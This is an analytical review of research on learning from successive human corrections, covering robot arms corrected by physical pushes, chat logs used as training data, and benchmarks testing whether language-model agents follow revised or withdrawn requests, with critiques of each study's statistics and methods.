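Hoegerman and Losey say the method learns a person's reward "asymptotically", meaning that the estimate becomes correct with enough computation, but this is guaranteed only if the inner round gets longer along with the outer one. Haran, Kang and Park (2024), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, explain that the original technique, called the exchange algorithm, requires S′ to be an exact draw from the model. The double version uses an approximate draw instead, and the usual checks on whether such a sampler has settled don't apply. Haran and colleagues still regard the double version as efficient and fairly easy to set up.

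In the cup example, the double version took only 20% longer than the simpler approximations for the same number of steps. But that example has only a single angle to simulate. A series of pushes on a real arm is much more complex to simulate at every step.

In simulations with 100 simulated people in each of three tasks, the double version estimated the weights more accurately than the other approximations. The simulated people gave separate demonstrations, so only the study with real users tested learning from a series of corrections.

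### The study with ten users

Ten people from the Virginia Tech community, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, corrected a robot arm in three tasks. In one, the arm pushed a box. In another, it had to press a button and reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In the last, it offered someone coffee and then moved away. For each task, the researchers chose three sets of weights, showed participants the ideal motion for each set, and asked them to teach the robot that motion.

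Hoegerman and Losey then used the corrections to estimate the weights with all four treatments of the normaliser: ignoring it, sampling, taking the largest term and double Metropolis–Hastings. They ran each one in a separate version and a dependent version. The dependent versions had lower error overall. Among these, double Metropolis–Hastings had the lowest error and regret, ahead of the largest-term approximation that Li and colleagues had used. So the advantage of looking at the whole series does not seem to come from one badly chosen normaliser.

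The paper overstates the statistical significance of its main result. It reports F(1, 29) = 10.1 with p < .001 for the difference between separate and dependent learning, but that F statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0035, which is still significant. Hoegerman's master's thesis, *Inferring the Human's Objective for Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), repeats the study with the same p-value and no new data on sequences.

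The 29 is a bigger concern. It fits an analysis that treated 30 averages, one for each person on each task, as if they came from 30 different people. But someone who gives clear corrections while pushing a box probably also gives clear ones while offering coffee. If the three results from each person had a correlation of 0.5, the 30 averages would carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. F would drop to around 5, and with ten people the p-value would be close to 0.05. The real correlation could be lower or higher. The result is encouraging, but much less firm than p < .001 implies.

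### How far do the results reach?

The two studies with real robot arms involved 19 people in total, and both made learning easier for the robot than it would be in a kitchen. The researchers decided what each participant should want and showed them the correct motion before they started. Someone unpacking their own groceries may have only a vague idea of where the bag should go, and may change their mind once they see it moving. In the grocery-bag study, the robot also had only three objectives to choose from, and one of them was always right.

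Li and colleagues also told participants to correct the robot as well as they could with as little effort as possible. This instruction nearly restates the assumption behind the accumulated evidence. People who push out of irritation, or give the arm an extra nudge to be safe, might fit the model less well.

The choice of δ and λ could matter a great deal, and Li and colleagues set both by hand without publishing the values. In the invented grocery example, the robot favors the right explanation by 2.7 to 1 when each push subtracts 1 point. With no penalty, it can't tell the two explanations apart, because someone who doesn't care about the bag has no reason to skip the second push. With a penalty of 3 points, it favors the wrong explanation by 1.6 to 1, because someone who cared about the bag would have done better to leave the robot alone. Designers could estimate these settings from recorded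 corrections, but people may differ in how much they mind pushing.

Longer series of corrections also take more computation. A motion with 20 timesteps offers 190 ways to place two pushes, 15,504 ways to place five and 184,756 ways to place ten. For each placement it tries, the robot has to optimise all the forces, and it has to repeat the search for every candidate θ. This is manageable with three candidates and a handful of pushes, but it would be much harder with a continuous range of weights and an afternoon of corrections. A random search would also cover a smaller share of the possible placements as the number of pushes grows. Doing the computation in advance helps only if the robot already knows where it will start and what it will be carrying.

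Neither study measured whether the better estimates reduced the person's effort. Bajcsy and colleagues' 2017 study recorded how hard and how long people pushed, but the later papers report accuracy, error and regret. A robot that interprets a repair correctly would probably need fewer of them, but nobody has shown this for these methods.

No one seems to have independently replicated either study or directly extended the sequence likelihood to new tasks. Hoegerman and Losey's later study comes closest to a replication, but it used one arm, different tasks and no final-trajectory learner, and Losey also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

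Most other researchers have taken different approaches. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) replaces the list of features with a neural network. The robot generates distorted versions of what the person showed it and learns to give the person's version a higher reward. Unlike the sequence learner, this method doesn't require every feature to be named in advance.

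*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tests a system called FLEX on a series of five corrections. FLEX edits the robot's set of features as it goes along, and it had learned the user's reward by the end. The competing methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. This is useful evidence about what happens over many corrections, but the researchers designed the mistake that the user saw at each stage, so a correction did not have to repair damage from the one before.

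Ngui and colleagues' 2026 summary of work on pushes covers learning one correction at a time, tracking uncertainty, coping with noisy feedback and combining corrections with other kinds of input, but it doesn't include a method that scores a whole series of corrections. Wang and Fitzgerald's pairs likewise come from the motion around a single intervention. The shape-sorting recordings that they share with Wang and colleagues would be good for testing the sequence likelihood on a larger group, if they contain enough repeated corrections.

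## What happens when successive chat corrections become training data?

Chat logs contain far more corrections than any robot study has collected. WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, comes from people who agreed to share their chats in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. But most training methods need separate examples, so researchers have to split each conversation into pieces. If one correction narrows or withdraws an earlier one, the learner may then see only one of the two.

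### How often people correct a chatbot

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 of them from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly test chatbots, and 34 from WildChat. A message could contain no feedback, praise, or one of the four kinds of negative feedback described earlier, such as a rephrased request. After dropping one faulty LMSYS conversation, they counted these messages with feedback:

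| User message | LMSYS | WildChat | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 | 68% |
| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 | 81% |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 | 85% |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 | 98% |

Most of the feedback was negative. Someone who likes the second answer often ends the conversation, so conversations that reach a fifth message tend to be ones where something went wrong. The rise in negative feedback later in conversations therefore doesn't have to mean that people get harder to please.

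The exact shares are doubtful. The table's rows cover 327 messages, but its stated total is 433, and the text gives 443. Adding the 108 opening requests, which can't contain feedback, would bring 327 to 435, but the counts for LMSYS and WildChat still wouldn't match their own totals. The published scores for an automatic classifier tested on these conversations also conflict. One set implies that about two thirds of the messages contained feedback, and another implies about a quarter. The text claims only that feedback makes up more than half of later messages.

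Other counts of feedback in WildChat vary widely because studies define feedback differently. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used GPT-4o to classify 26.5% of all user messages, and 83% of those after the fifth turn, as renewed attempts at a task that include feedback. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, found dissatisfaction in only 27,711 of 628,467 messages, or 4.4%. Their classifier, GPT-4, missed about half of the messages that human annotators had marked as dissatisfied, so the true share is probably nearer 8%. The 27,711 messages came from 13,582 conversations, an average of two each, so one complaint is often followed by another.

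These classifiers capture little about how the complaints are related. Jin and colleagues gave theirs only the opening request and the current message. In one of their examples, a user asks for 20 summer-camp themes, then types "give me 20 more make them creative", then "give me 20 more". They label the last message a repeat without feedback. But the user probably still wants creative themes, and only the second message shows this.

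Programmers correct AI agents about as often. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, programs that edit files and run commands by themselves. By September 2026 the collection contained more than 229,000 user prompts. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its finished work in another 45.7%. The researchers used a language model to sort the pushback into corrections, rejections and reports of failure. If pushback were spread randomly across turns, about one turn in five would be pushback that immediately followed other pushback.

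Baumann and colleagues also classified whole sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps correcting the agent but doesn't change the goal. Users changed their goal midway in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code that the developer kept, and in 8.0% of the others. A single θ may therefore describe most sessions fairly well, at least among developers who volunteer to publish their logs. The corrections within a session may still depend on one another. For example, a report that a test now fails may concern damage from the user's last correction or a bug that was there all along, and both would count as reports of failure.

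### One label per answer

The crudest way to train on such logs is to record only whether the user's next message was positive or negative. A method called KTO then makes answers that drew praise more likely and those that drew complaints less likely.

The tenant asked for a more polite letter and then wrote "only the opening". Because she complained about both drafts, KTO trains the model to make both less likely. It doesn't take into account what she asked for or how her two messages relate, so it penalizes everything in the blunt draft, including the firm deadline she wanted to keep.

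Liu and colleagues tried KTO on two small models. KTO improved Mistral-7B, which started from very low scores, on both benchmarks they used. It left Vicuna-7B almost unchanged on the easier benchmark and lowered its score on the harder one from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with WildChat feedback. Praise can also mislead, since the researchers found that some users praise a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused.

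### Summarising what the user wants

Shi and colleagues keep more of the conversation. They turn complaints into preference pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4 finds a message in which the user is dissatisfied.
2. The conversation before the answer that provoked it becomes the prompt.
3. GPT-4 summarises the user's preferences from their feedback.
4. In one version of the dataset, the original answer becomes the worse half of the pair, and GPT-4 writes the better half with the summary as an instruction. In the other version, the model in training writes both halves and gets the summary only for the better one.

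The method doesn't require the chatbot's next draft to be an improvement, so it avoids one mistake from the example of the article that went from 600 words to 150 and then to 300.

The effect of linked corrections depends on how GPT-4 summarizes them. Under the published instructions, GPT-4 receives the conversation history and lists the user's preferences, so it can combine several messages. For the tenant, it could write "a polite opening and a firm deadline". But the instructions don't mention the order of messages, or corrections that narrow or cancel others, so GPT-4 could also write "prefers a polite tone" and omit the limit she set. The researchers compared GPT-4 with human annotators at spotting dissatisfaction and judging answers, but those comparisons did not cover the summaries.

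Their classifier recorded one kind of link between messages by labelling a message a "refinement" if it repeated or sharpened the user's previous instruction. It had no label for messages that withdrew an instruction. The researchers built the pairs from the satisfaction labels and did not use the refinement label.

GPT-4 also uses these summaries as checklists when it judges the trained models. Without the checklists, LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback won 45.5% of comparisons and lost 38.8% against a version trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset without real users' feedback. With them, it won 50.8%. But if GPT-4 tends to miss when one correction limits another, the training answers and the checklists will contain the same mistake, and a model can score well by repeating it.

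Much of the improvement on standard benchmarks came from using answers written by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow general instructions, training on WildFeedback with GPT-4's answers raised the score of Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, from 24.3 to 34.9. Training on UltraFeedback instead, also with new answers by GPT-4, raised it to 32.5. The researchers report that WildFeedback consistently did better than UltraFeedback, but for Qwen 2 with GPT-4's answers it did slightly worse on two of the four published scores.

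### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues ask the model to revise its answer using the user's follow-up, then train it to prefer the revision to the original. The earlier turns stay in the prompt, so the model can use "make it more polite" to interpret "only the opening".

They also add a persona, a summary of up to five points about how the user likes the assistant to respond. It is based only on the user's messages from many conversations, without the chatbot's replies. This may capture a lasting preference, such as a liking for statistics, but a correction like "only the opening" is hard to understand without the letter it refers to.

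Two of their choices weaken the links between turns. They left out conversations of more than ten turns, which are likely to include the longest runs of corrections. They also wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, so they kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B. The users never saw these new answers, so "You cut too much" may now follow an answer that cut nothing. This step replaces b_t, the behaviour that the person was correcting, which even the simplified product for independent corrections includes.

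Filtering may remove still more linked corrections. Jin and colleagues count "feedback inconsistent with earlier requests" as noise, along with harmful feedback and poor prompts. A retraction is always inconsistent with an earlier request, and a refinement can look inconsistent too. Their filter uses a reward model to drop revisions that score below the original, among others. The gain on their main test was 2.5 points without the filter and more than 22 with it. They don't break down the discarded pairs, so it is unclear how many came from linked corrections and how many were useless.

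### Learning from the next message

In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use a method called self-distillation, which requires no labels, summaries or rewritten answers. A chatbot can often improve an answer once it has read the user's reply, so they train the model to respond from the start as it would have if it had already seen that reply.

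The method works on tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model produces one at a time. For each token in the original answer, it calculates a log-ratio:

A = log P(token | history, next message, answer so far) − log P(token | history, answer so far)

The same model computes both probabilities. The researchers get the probability that takes the next message into account by inserting that message into the prompt, introducing it as a future user message and telling the model to use it as a guide. Training then makes tokens with a positive log-ratio more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

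Suppose a chatbot starts an email to a colleague with "Hey", which it gave a probability of 0.30, and the user replies that the email should be more formal. With that reply in the prompt, the probability of "Hey" falls to 0.03. The log-ratio is log(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3, so training discourages the word. The colleague's name is equally likely with or without the reply, so its log-ratio is about zero. One reply can therefore affect some words and leave others alone, which a single label for the whole answer cannot do. If the user's next message is instead about something unrelated, such as a sum, nearly all the log-ratios are close to zero.

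The researchers link this to the noisily rational model. They assume that a user picks the next message in a noisily rational way, and that the language model takes account of it as Bayes' rule would. The log-ratio for a whole answer, averaged over what the user might write next, is then

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where r is the user's reward for answer y after history x, and Z is a normaliser. They interpret this as showing that the method implicitly maximises the user's reward. But Z depends on the answer, so it can't be ignored. Suppose one answer is worth 5 to the user whatever she writes next, and another is worth 1. Log Z is then 5 for one and 1 for the other, so both averages are zero and the better answer gets no advantage. The formula measures how much an answer changes what the user is likely to write, which need not match how much she likes it. The case for the method therefore rests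 on its experiments.

### Fifty thousand overlapping examples

For those experiments, Kleine Buening and colleagues started with about 20,000 conversations from WildFeedback. About 6,000 had no follow-up message. The other 14,000 gave around 50,000 examples, each with a history, an answer and the user's next message.

The examples overlap because each history contains the earlier exchanges from the same conversation, but training treats them as separate. If errors on examples from the same conversation had a correlation of 0.5, then 50,000 examples, at about 3.6 per conversation, would be equivalent to about 22,000 independent ones. The 0.5 is a guess, and the calculation assumes that all conversations are equally long.

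In long conversations, the researchers kept only the last five messages of the history, counting both the user's and the assistant's. The history always ends with a user message, so it can include at most three messages from the user. If a user asks for no exclamation marks and then sends three more messages, the history no longer includes her request.

The method turns the tenant's conversation into two training examples. In the first, the answer is the blunt letter and the next message is "make it more polite". The log-ratios will probably discourage blunt wording throughout the letter, including the firm deadline. In the second, the answer is the softened letter and the next message is "only the opening". The history now includes "make it more polite", so the model can interpret "only the opening" as a request to soften only that part, and discourage the softened deadline.

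The tenant's reply, "only the opening", doesn't change what the model learned from "make it more polite", because only the message straight after an answer serves as hindsight. Even if a user fully withdraws a request, the training example built on it stays the same, whether or not the model obeys the withdrawal during the conversation. The tenant's two examples may not cancel out either, because they have different conversation histories. The next person who wants a letter to a landlord will start with a plain request, as in the example that discouraged the firm deadline.

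Despite this, training on the logs improved most of the scores for Qwen3-8B and had mixed effects on the smaller Qwen3-4B:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat | Qwen3-4B before | After WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general instructions | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval, instructions a program can check | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
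| Arena-Hard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

Many of the changes are about a point or less, and the researchers give no margins of error for these scores. The larger gains suggest that the next message is useful on the whole. But these benchmarks consist mostly of single requests, so they would hardly show whether a model had learned the wrong lesson from a correction that the user later narrowed.

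### A simulated user whose preference flips

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether the method can adapt to one user's preferences. Qwen3-4B summarised texts for a user simulated by Qwen3-8B, who preferred concise, casual answers suitable for beginners. The trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions and in more than 95% after 200. In another run, the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned.

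That is good evidence that old training doesn't stop the model from adapting when a preference changes. It doesn't show that the model can handle corrections that depend on one another, because the simulated user, Qwen3-8B, had no memory. For each reply, it received a description of the user's taste, one request and one answer, and was told to judge only that answer. Once the taste and the answer are fixed, earlier corrections can't affect the next one, so the corrections are conditionally independent by design.

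The simulated user can't withdraw or limit an earlier message. After the flip, she complains about different things, and the model gets many new complaints to learn from. A real user may withdraw a remark once, briefly, and expect that to be enough.

Another experiment introduced three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. Qwen3-8B kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. This time Claude Haiku 4.5 simulated the users and judged the results, because smaller models had been too unreliable, but it followed the same instructions to look at one answer at a time.

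### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

Liu and colleagues doubt that the content of complaints adds much. They took answers that had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write replacements. One set of replacements took the complaint into account, and the other started from scratch. They then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on each set:

| Logs and model | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, with complaint |
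|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints improved results in three of four cases on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but worsened them in all four on WildBench, which has long and detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess at unspoken wishes, which interferes when the instructions are already clear.

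Their method could also make good feedback look like noise. GPT-4o-mini wrote each replacement from one request, one answer and one complaint, without the earlier conversation. Late in a conversation, the "request" may itself be a correction, such as "make it more polite", that omits the original task. The researchers acknowledge the related simplifications of giving feedback the same weight wherever it occurs and assuming that it always concerns the latest answer, although users sometimes want to change an earlier one.

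Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied in September with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that feedback works and that automated judges fail to detect this. To have a known right answer, they took good answers to hard questions and planted an error in each, for example by swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback that explained the fix.

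With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, repaired 95.6% of its errors, up from 86.3% without it. Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, gained 32 or 35 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. Even feedback that said only that the answer was wrong helped a little. On 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the success rate rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller.

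The results with planted errors are more convincing than those from real conversations. An automated judge decided whether each problem was solved, and it agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but the kappa was only 0.24 on the real conversations. The judge also checked whether the answer had done what the feedback asked, which favours a model that has read the feedback.

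Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took the cases where only the answer written with feedback solved the problem, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge which answer was better. With planted errors, it chose the repaired answer 54.6% of the time for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller. With real feedback, it did so 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% is about what choosing at random among the three verdicts would give. The judge often rewarded changes of style and missed the repair.

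This could explain why, in another of Liu and colleagues' tests, a reward model usually preferred answers written from scratch. It explains their training results less well, because the trained models answered new benchmark questions, which included no user's complaint for the judge to overlook. The same judge, GPT-4, also scored both benchmarks, and the complaints helped on one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they didn't train a model.

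Jin and colleagues trained one model on answers revised using the user's follow-up and another on answers rewritten from scratch. When a judge took each user's tastes into account, the first model won 52.0% of comparisons with ChatGPT's original answers, and the second won 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which doesn't consider a particular user, the two were almost level at 35.2% and 34.7%. These results support training on follow-ups, which may be most useful for learning what a particular person wants.

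Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only feedback that should apply to anyone who asks the same question, which was 47.9% of what they found. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the researchers leave out that remark. This filter makes sense for training a general chatbot, but it removes many of the messages in which people narrow an earlier request to suit themselves.

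Neither side of the dispute tests whether corrections depend on one another. Both give the model one piece of feedback per answer, and neither compares this with giving it all the user's requests so far. If "only the opening" leads to a worse letter when the model hasn't seen the earlier requests, the message could be noise, or it could be clear to anyone who had read the previous one.

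## Do language models follow a correction that withdraws an earlier one?

Language models often keep following requirements that the user has dropped or replaced in the same conversation. They also make the opposite mistake and abandon things they should have kept. Training on chat logs can likewise leave a model with lessons from requests that users later withdrew, but withdrawals should be easier to handle within a single conversation, because the model has both the request and its withdrawal in context.

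Researchers or language models wrote almost all the corrections in these experiments. Users often push back in real coding sessions, but those sessions rarely include an agreed final request to check the work against. The results therefore show how models handle test messages, not how often real users encounter these failures.

### What each kind of revision asks for

Suppose someone asks an agent, a language model that can use tools, to organise a company dinner, and then changes the request while the agent is working. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, test five kinds of revision:

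| Revision | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | "Also invite the marketing team" | Keep everything and do the extra task |
| Narrowing | "Spend no more than $5,000" | Check existing bookings against the new limit |
| Replacing | "Make it an outdoor barbecue" | Drop the old plan and redo whatever depended on it |
| Cancelling | "Forget the band" | Undo what it did only for the band and leave the rest |
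| Reordering | "Send the invitations first" | Do the same tasks in a new order |

Adding and narrowing are refinements, cancelling is a retraction, and replacing combines a retraction with a new request. These labels don't show whether the person misspoke or changed their mind.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, treat a request as a set of requirements, G, and each revision as an edit to the set:

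- adding g gives G ∪ {g}, the old set with g put in;
- cancelling g gives G \ {g}, the old set with g taken out;
- replacing g with g′ gives (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

Cancelling "no live music" therefore leaves no requirement about music at all. It isn't a request for a band.

*DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes corrections that replace an earlier requirement only if a condition is met. For example, a user who asked for a daytime flight later says that an overnight one is acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The agent has to check the prices to find out whether the first requirement still holds.

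### Undoing work already done

An agent that has only planned to hire a band can forget about it, but one that has already hired the band must cancel the booking. Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to undo them:

- Read-only actions, such as searching for a venue, need no undoing.
- Reversible actions have an exact opposite. The agent can delete a file it created.
- Compensable actions have no exact opposite, but the agent can make amends. It can send a correction after an email, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
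- Irreversible actions, such as a settled payment, are beyond repair.

If a revision conflicts with an irreversible action, no agent can fully satisfy it, however capable it is.

Their rule is to find the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undo everything from that point on, and make a new plan. They prove that, under some assumptions, this is the cheapest point to go back to. But this can also undo later work that was fine. If the agent hired a band and then a photographer, cancelling the band would make it cancel the photographer too.

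The researchers tested the rule on three simulated jobs: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. They wrote revisions that contradicted the agent's first compensable action, and delivered each one right after that action. There was no later work to lose, so these runs could not reveal the photographer problem. The agent was DeepSeek-V3, and a separate copy of the model scored the results from 1 to 5:

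| How the agent handled the revision | Adding | Narrowing | Replacing | Cancelling | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knew about it from the start | 3.94 | 3.33 | 3.68 | 4.94 | 3.50 |
| Undid the conflict and replanned | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.93 | 2.94 | 3.11 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.34 | 2.93 | 3.08 | 3.46 | 3.22 |
| Read it and carried on | 3.63 | 1.92 | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.93 |
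| Ignored it | 3.19 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 2.06 | 1.07 |

An agent that knew about the cancellation from the start did almost perfectly, perhaps because it had less to do. An agent that learned of the cancellation midway and undid what conflicted with it scored 2.00 points lower, compared with gaps of 0.34 to 0.75 for the other kinds of revision. Agents that started again and agents that carried on also fell furthest behind on cancellations.

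Zhai and colleagues nevertheless call cancellation "the easiest revision type for all methods" because it doesn't conflict with existing actions. That contradicts their own set-up, in which every revision conflicted with an existing action. Cancellation was easiest only for the agent that knew in advance and the one that started again. Leaving a cancelled requirement out of a plan is much easier than removing it after the agent has acted on it.

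Each score averages about 29 runs, so the standard error of each gap is roughly 0.25 if the runs are independent, and chance is unlikely to explain why cancellation stands out. The advantage of the rule itself is less certain, because with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent, undoing the conflict scored 2.07 and ignoring the user scored 2.08.

### Interrupting web agents

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested interruptions on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a forum. They started with 165 tasks that had known answers. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each request to leave out a detail, include a wrong one or add an unnecessary one, then wrote a message correcting the request. The researchers reviewed the messages by hand.

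To time the message, they first let the agent work on the flawed request without interruption. They then repeated the run and sent the message after 60% of the original number of actions. The table gives the number of tasks completed correctly, with the number completed without the message in brackets:

| Model | Addition | Replacement | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 (22) | 89 (4) | 85 (50) |
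| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 (22) | 68 (7) | 64 (43) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 (14) | 61 (8) | 62 (29) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49 (19) | 43 (3) | 49 (27) |
| Qwen3 | 44 (14) | 43 (1) | 47 (33) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 (14) | 29 (4) | 32 (21) |

These counts come from the paper's breakdown of paired runs. Two appendix captions reverse the labels, but only the main text's definition fits the published success curves.

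Retraction scores are about as high as those for the other two types, but they may make retraction look easier than it is. The numbers in brackets show that Opus completed 50 of the retraction tasks without receiving the message that was supposed to be necessary. This can happen because an extra requirement often doesn't change the answer. If a user asks for the cheapest red kettle and the cheapest kettle happens to be red, the agent should choose the same kettle whether or not it hears "any colour is fine".

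A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that the model failed without the message. Opus completed 53% of these after a replacement, 49% after an addition and 36% after a retraction. Retraction had the lowest rate for all six models. Part of the difference may come from selection, because removing the retraction tasks that models could do without the message leaves a harder set.

Zou and colleagues also report that smaller models handle late interruptions worse. That finding is doubtful because the table behind it gives Haiku and DeepSeek identical scores on all five websites at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

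One of their examples shows how an agent can acknowledge a message without obeying it. A user wanted to compare walking and driving times to a university, then asked to start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh, instead. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the website's form and reported times for the wrong journey. In the correct run, the agent changed the starting point and recalculated the route.

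In the DynaRev benchmark, Zhang and colleagues instead send each revision when the agent reaches a stage that any successful attempt must pass through, such as seeing the search results. On average, the first such stage came 57% of the way through a run, with a standard deviation of 28.5 percentage points. Messages sent at a fixed 60% mark would therefore reach agents at very different stages of the task.

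DynaRev has 181 tasks, which the researchers built with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and checked by hand. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each met every requirement in 28% to 43% of the tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first on this measure, but its ranking deserves some caution because it also helped build the tasks and judged all the results.

The agents responded appropriately right after a revision about two thirds of the time, but this only weakly predicted the outcome. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, final satisfaction with a revision was 0.72 out of 1 after an appropriate response and 0.70 after an inappropriate one.

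The benchmark has no revisions that only cancel a requirement, but some replace one requirement with another, which withdraws the earlier one. All five models scored lower when a revision replaced a requirement than when it added one on tasks from one source, but higher on tasks from the other. The tasks differed between the groups, so the results don't show that replacing is harder in general.

### Why old requirements persist

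Zhang, Cao and colleagues built IntentFlux, a benchmark that turns coding, maths, database and other tasks into conversations in which the user withdraws some requirements and replaces others. They included a withdrawn requirement only if still obeying it would change the grade. DeepSeek-V4-Flash simulated the user.

Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, got full marks on 58% to 64% of tasks when the user stated the final request once. In the conversations with the most changes, the share fell to between 18% and 26%. Length was not the main reason. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.78 for a single message, 0.73 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.47 for an equally long one with changes. But the conversation without changes gave the whole request at the start, so some of the drop from 0.73 to 0.47 may come from having to piece the request together.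 The test also doesn't separate withdrawals from replacements.

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly changed the value of a variable and then asked models for the current one. Of 333 errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 331 were old values of the right variable and two were values of something else.

Unrelated values became more common when the conversations covered several preferences. If the user had recently updated a different preference, Qwen gave an old value 16.0% of the time and a value from another preference 16.5% of the time. But if the user mentioned the old value again near the question, old values made up at least three quarters of the answers.

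People usually have to name what they are retracting, and that mention can lead a model to repeat it. In one test conversation, a user preferred visual learning, switched to reading, and later remarked that "visual" was no longer current. Qwen still answered "visual". Moving such a remark closer to the question raised Qwen's rate of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no outdated answers with the remark in either position.

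The model had not lost the current value. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read it from the model's internal state. Even when Qwen answered with an old value, the classifier gave the current one an average probability of 85%. They trace the error to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. Attention gives each position a score s and converts the scores into shares. Among the competing values, the current one gets

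share = exp(s_current) / [exp(s_current) + sum over old values of exp(s_old)]

Suppose the current value gets three times as much attention as any single old value. Its share is 3/4 when there is one old value but 3/9 when there are six, so the six old values together get twice as much attention as the current one. In Qwen, the old values' measured share of attention was 19 percentage points higher when the model failed than when it answered correctly, after allowing for length.

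A shift in attention could be a symptom of the error rather than its cause. To test this, the researchers used Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and disabled the attention components that favoured old values. This corrected 38% of old-value errors, compared with 9% when they disabled random components from the same layers.

Stronger models still make many errors on harder material. Guo and colleagues generated logs of 2,048 dependent moves, such as parcels changing places in a warehouse, and asked where things had ended up. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and a length limit cut off nine of its other answers. Both models got all 40 right when given only the final state. But working through the logs also takes a long calculation, so not all the errors come from using old information. On 96 shorter prompts about purchasing and scheduling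 with revised constraints, four reasoning models each chose the best action in 88 to 95 cases.

### Dropping too much

A model that discarded everything connected with a withdrawn requirement would avoid stale answers, but it would also discard some answers that are still right. Suppose an agent picks a restaurant because it has parking, and the user then says that parking doesn't matter. The restaurant may still be the best choice because it is also the cheapest.

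Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested this with a rule that selects the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody does. In one version, candidate B had priority and scored 9, while A scored 7 and C scored 5. When the researchers withdrew the statement that B had priority, B was still the right answer because B had the highest score. In other versions, someone else had the highest score, so the answer had to change.

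Ten open models all answered correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, their average accuracy was 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Brief written reasoning raised the second figure to 74.5%. In some of that reasoning, the models left B out of the comparison, as if withdrawing B's priority had disqualified B.

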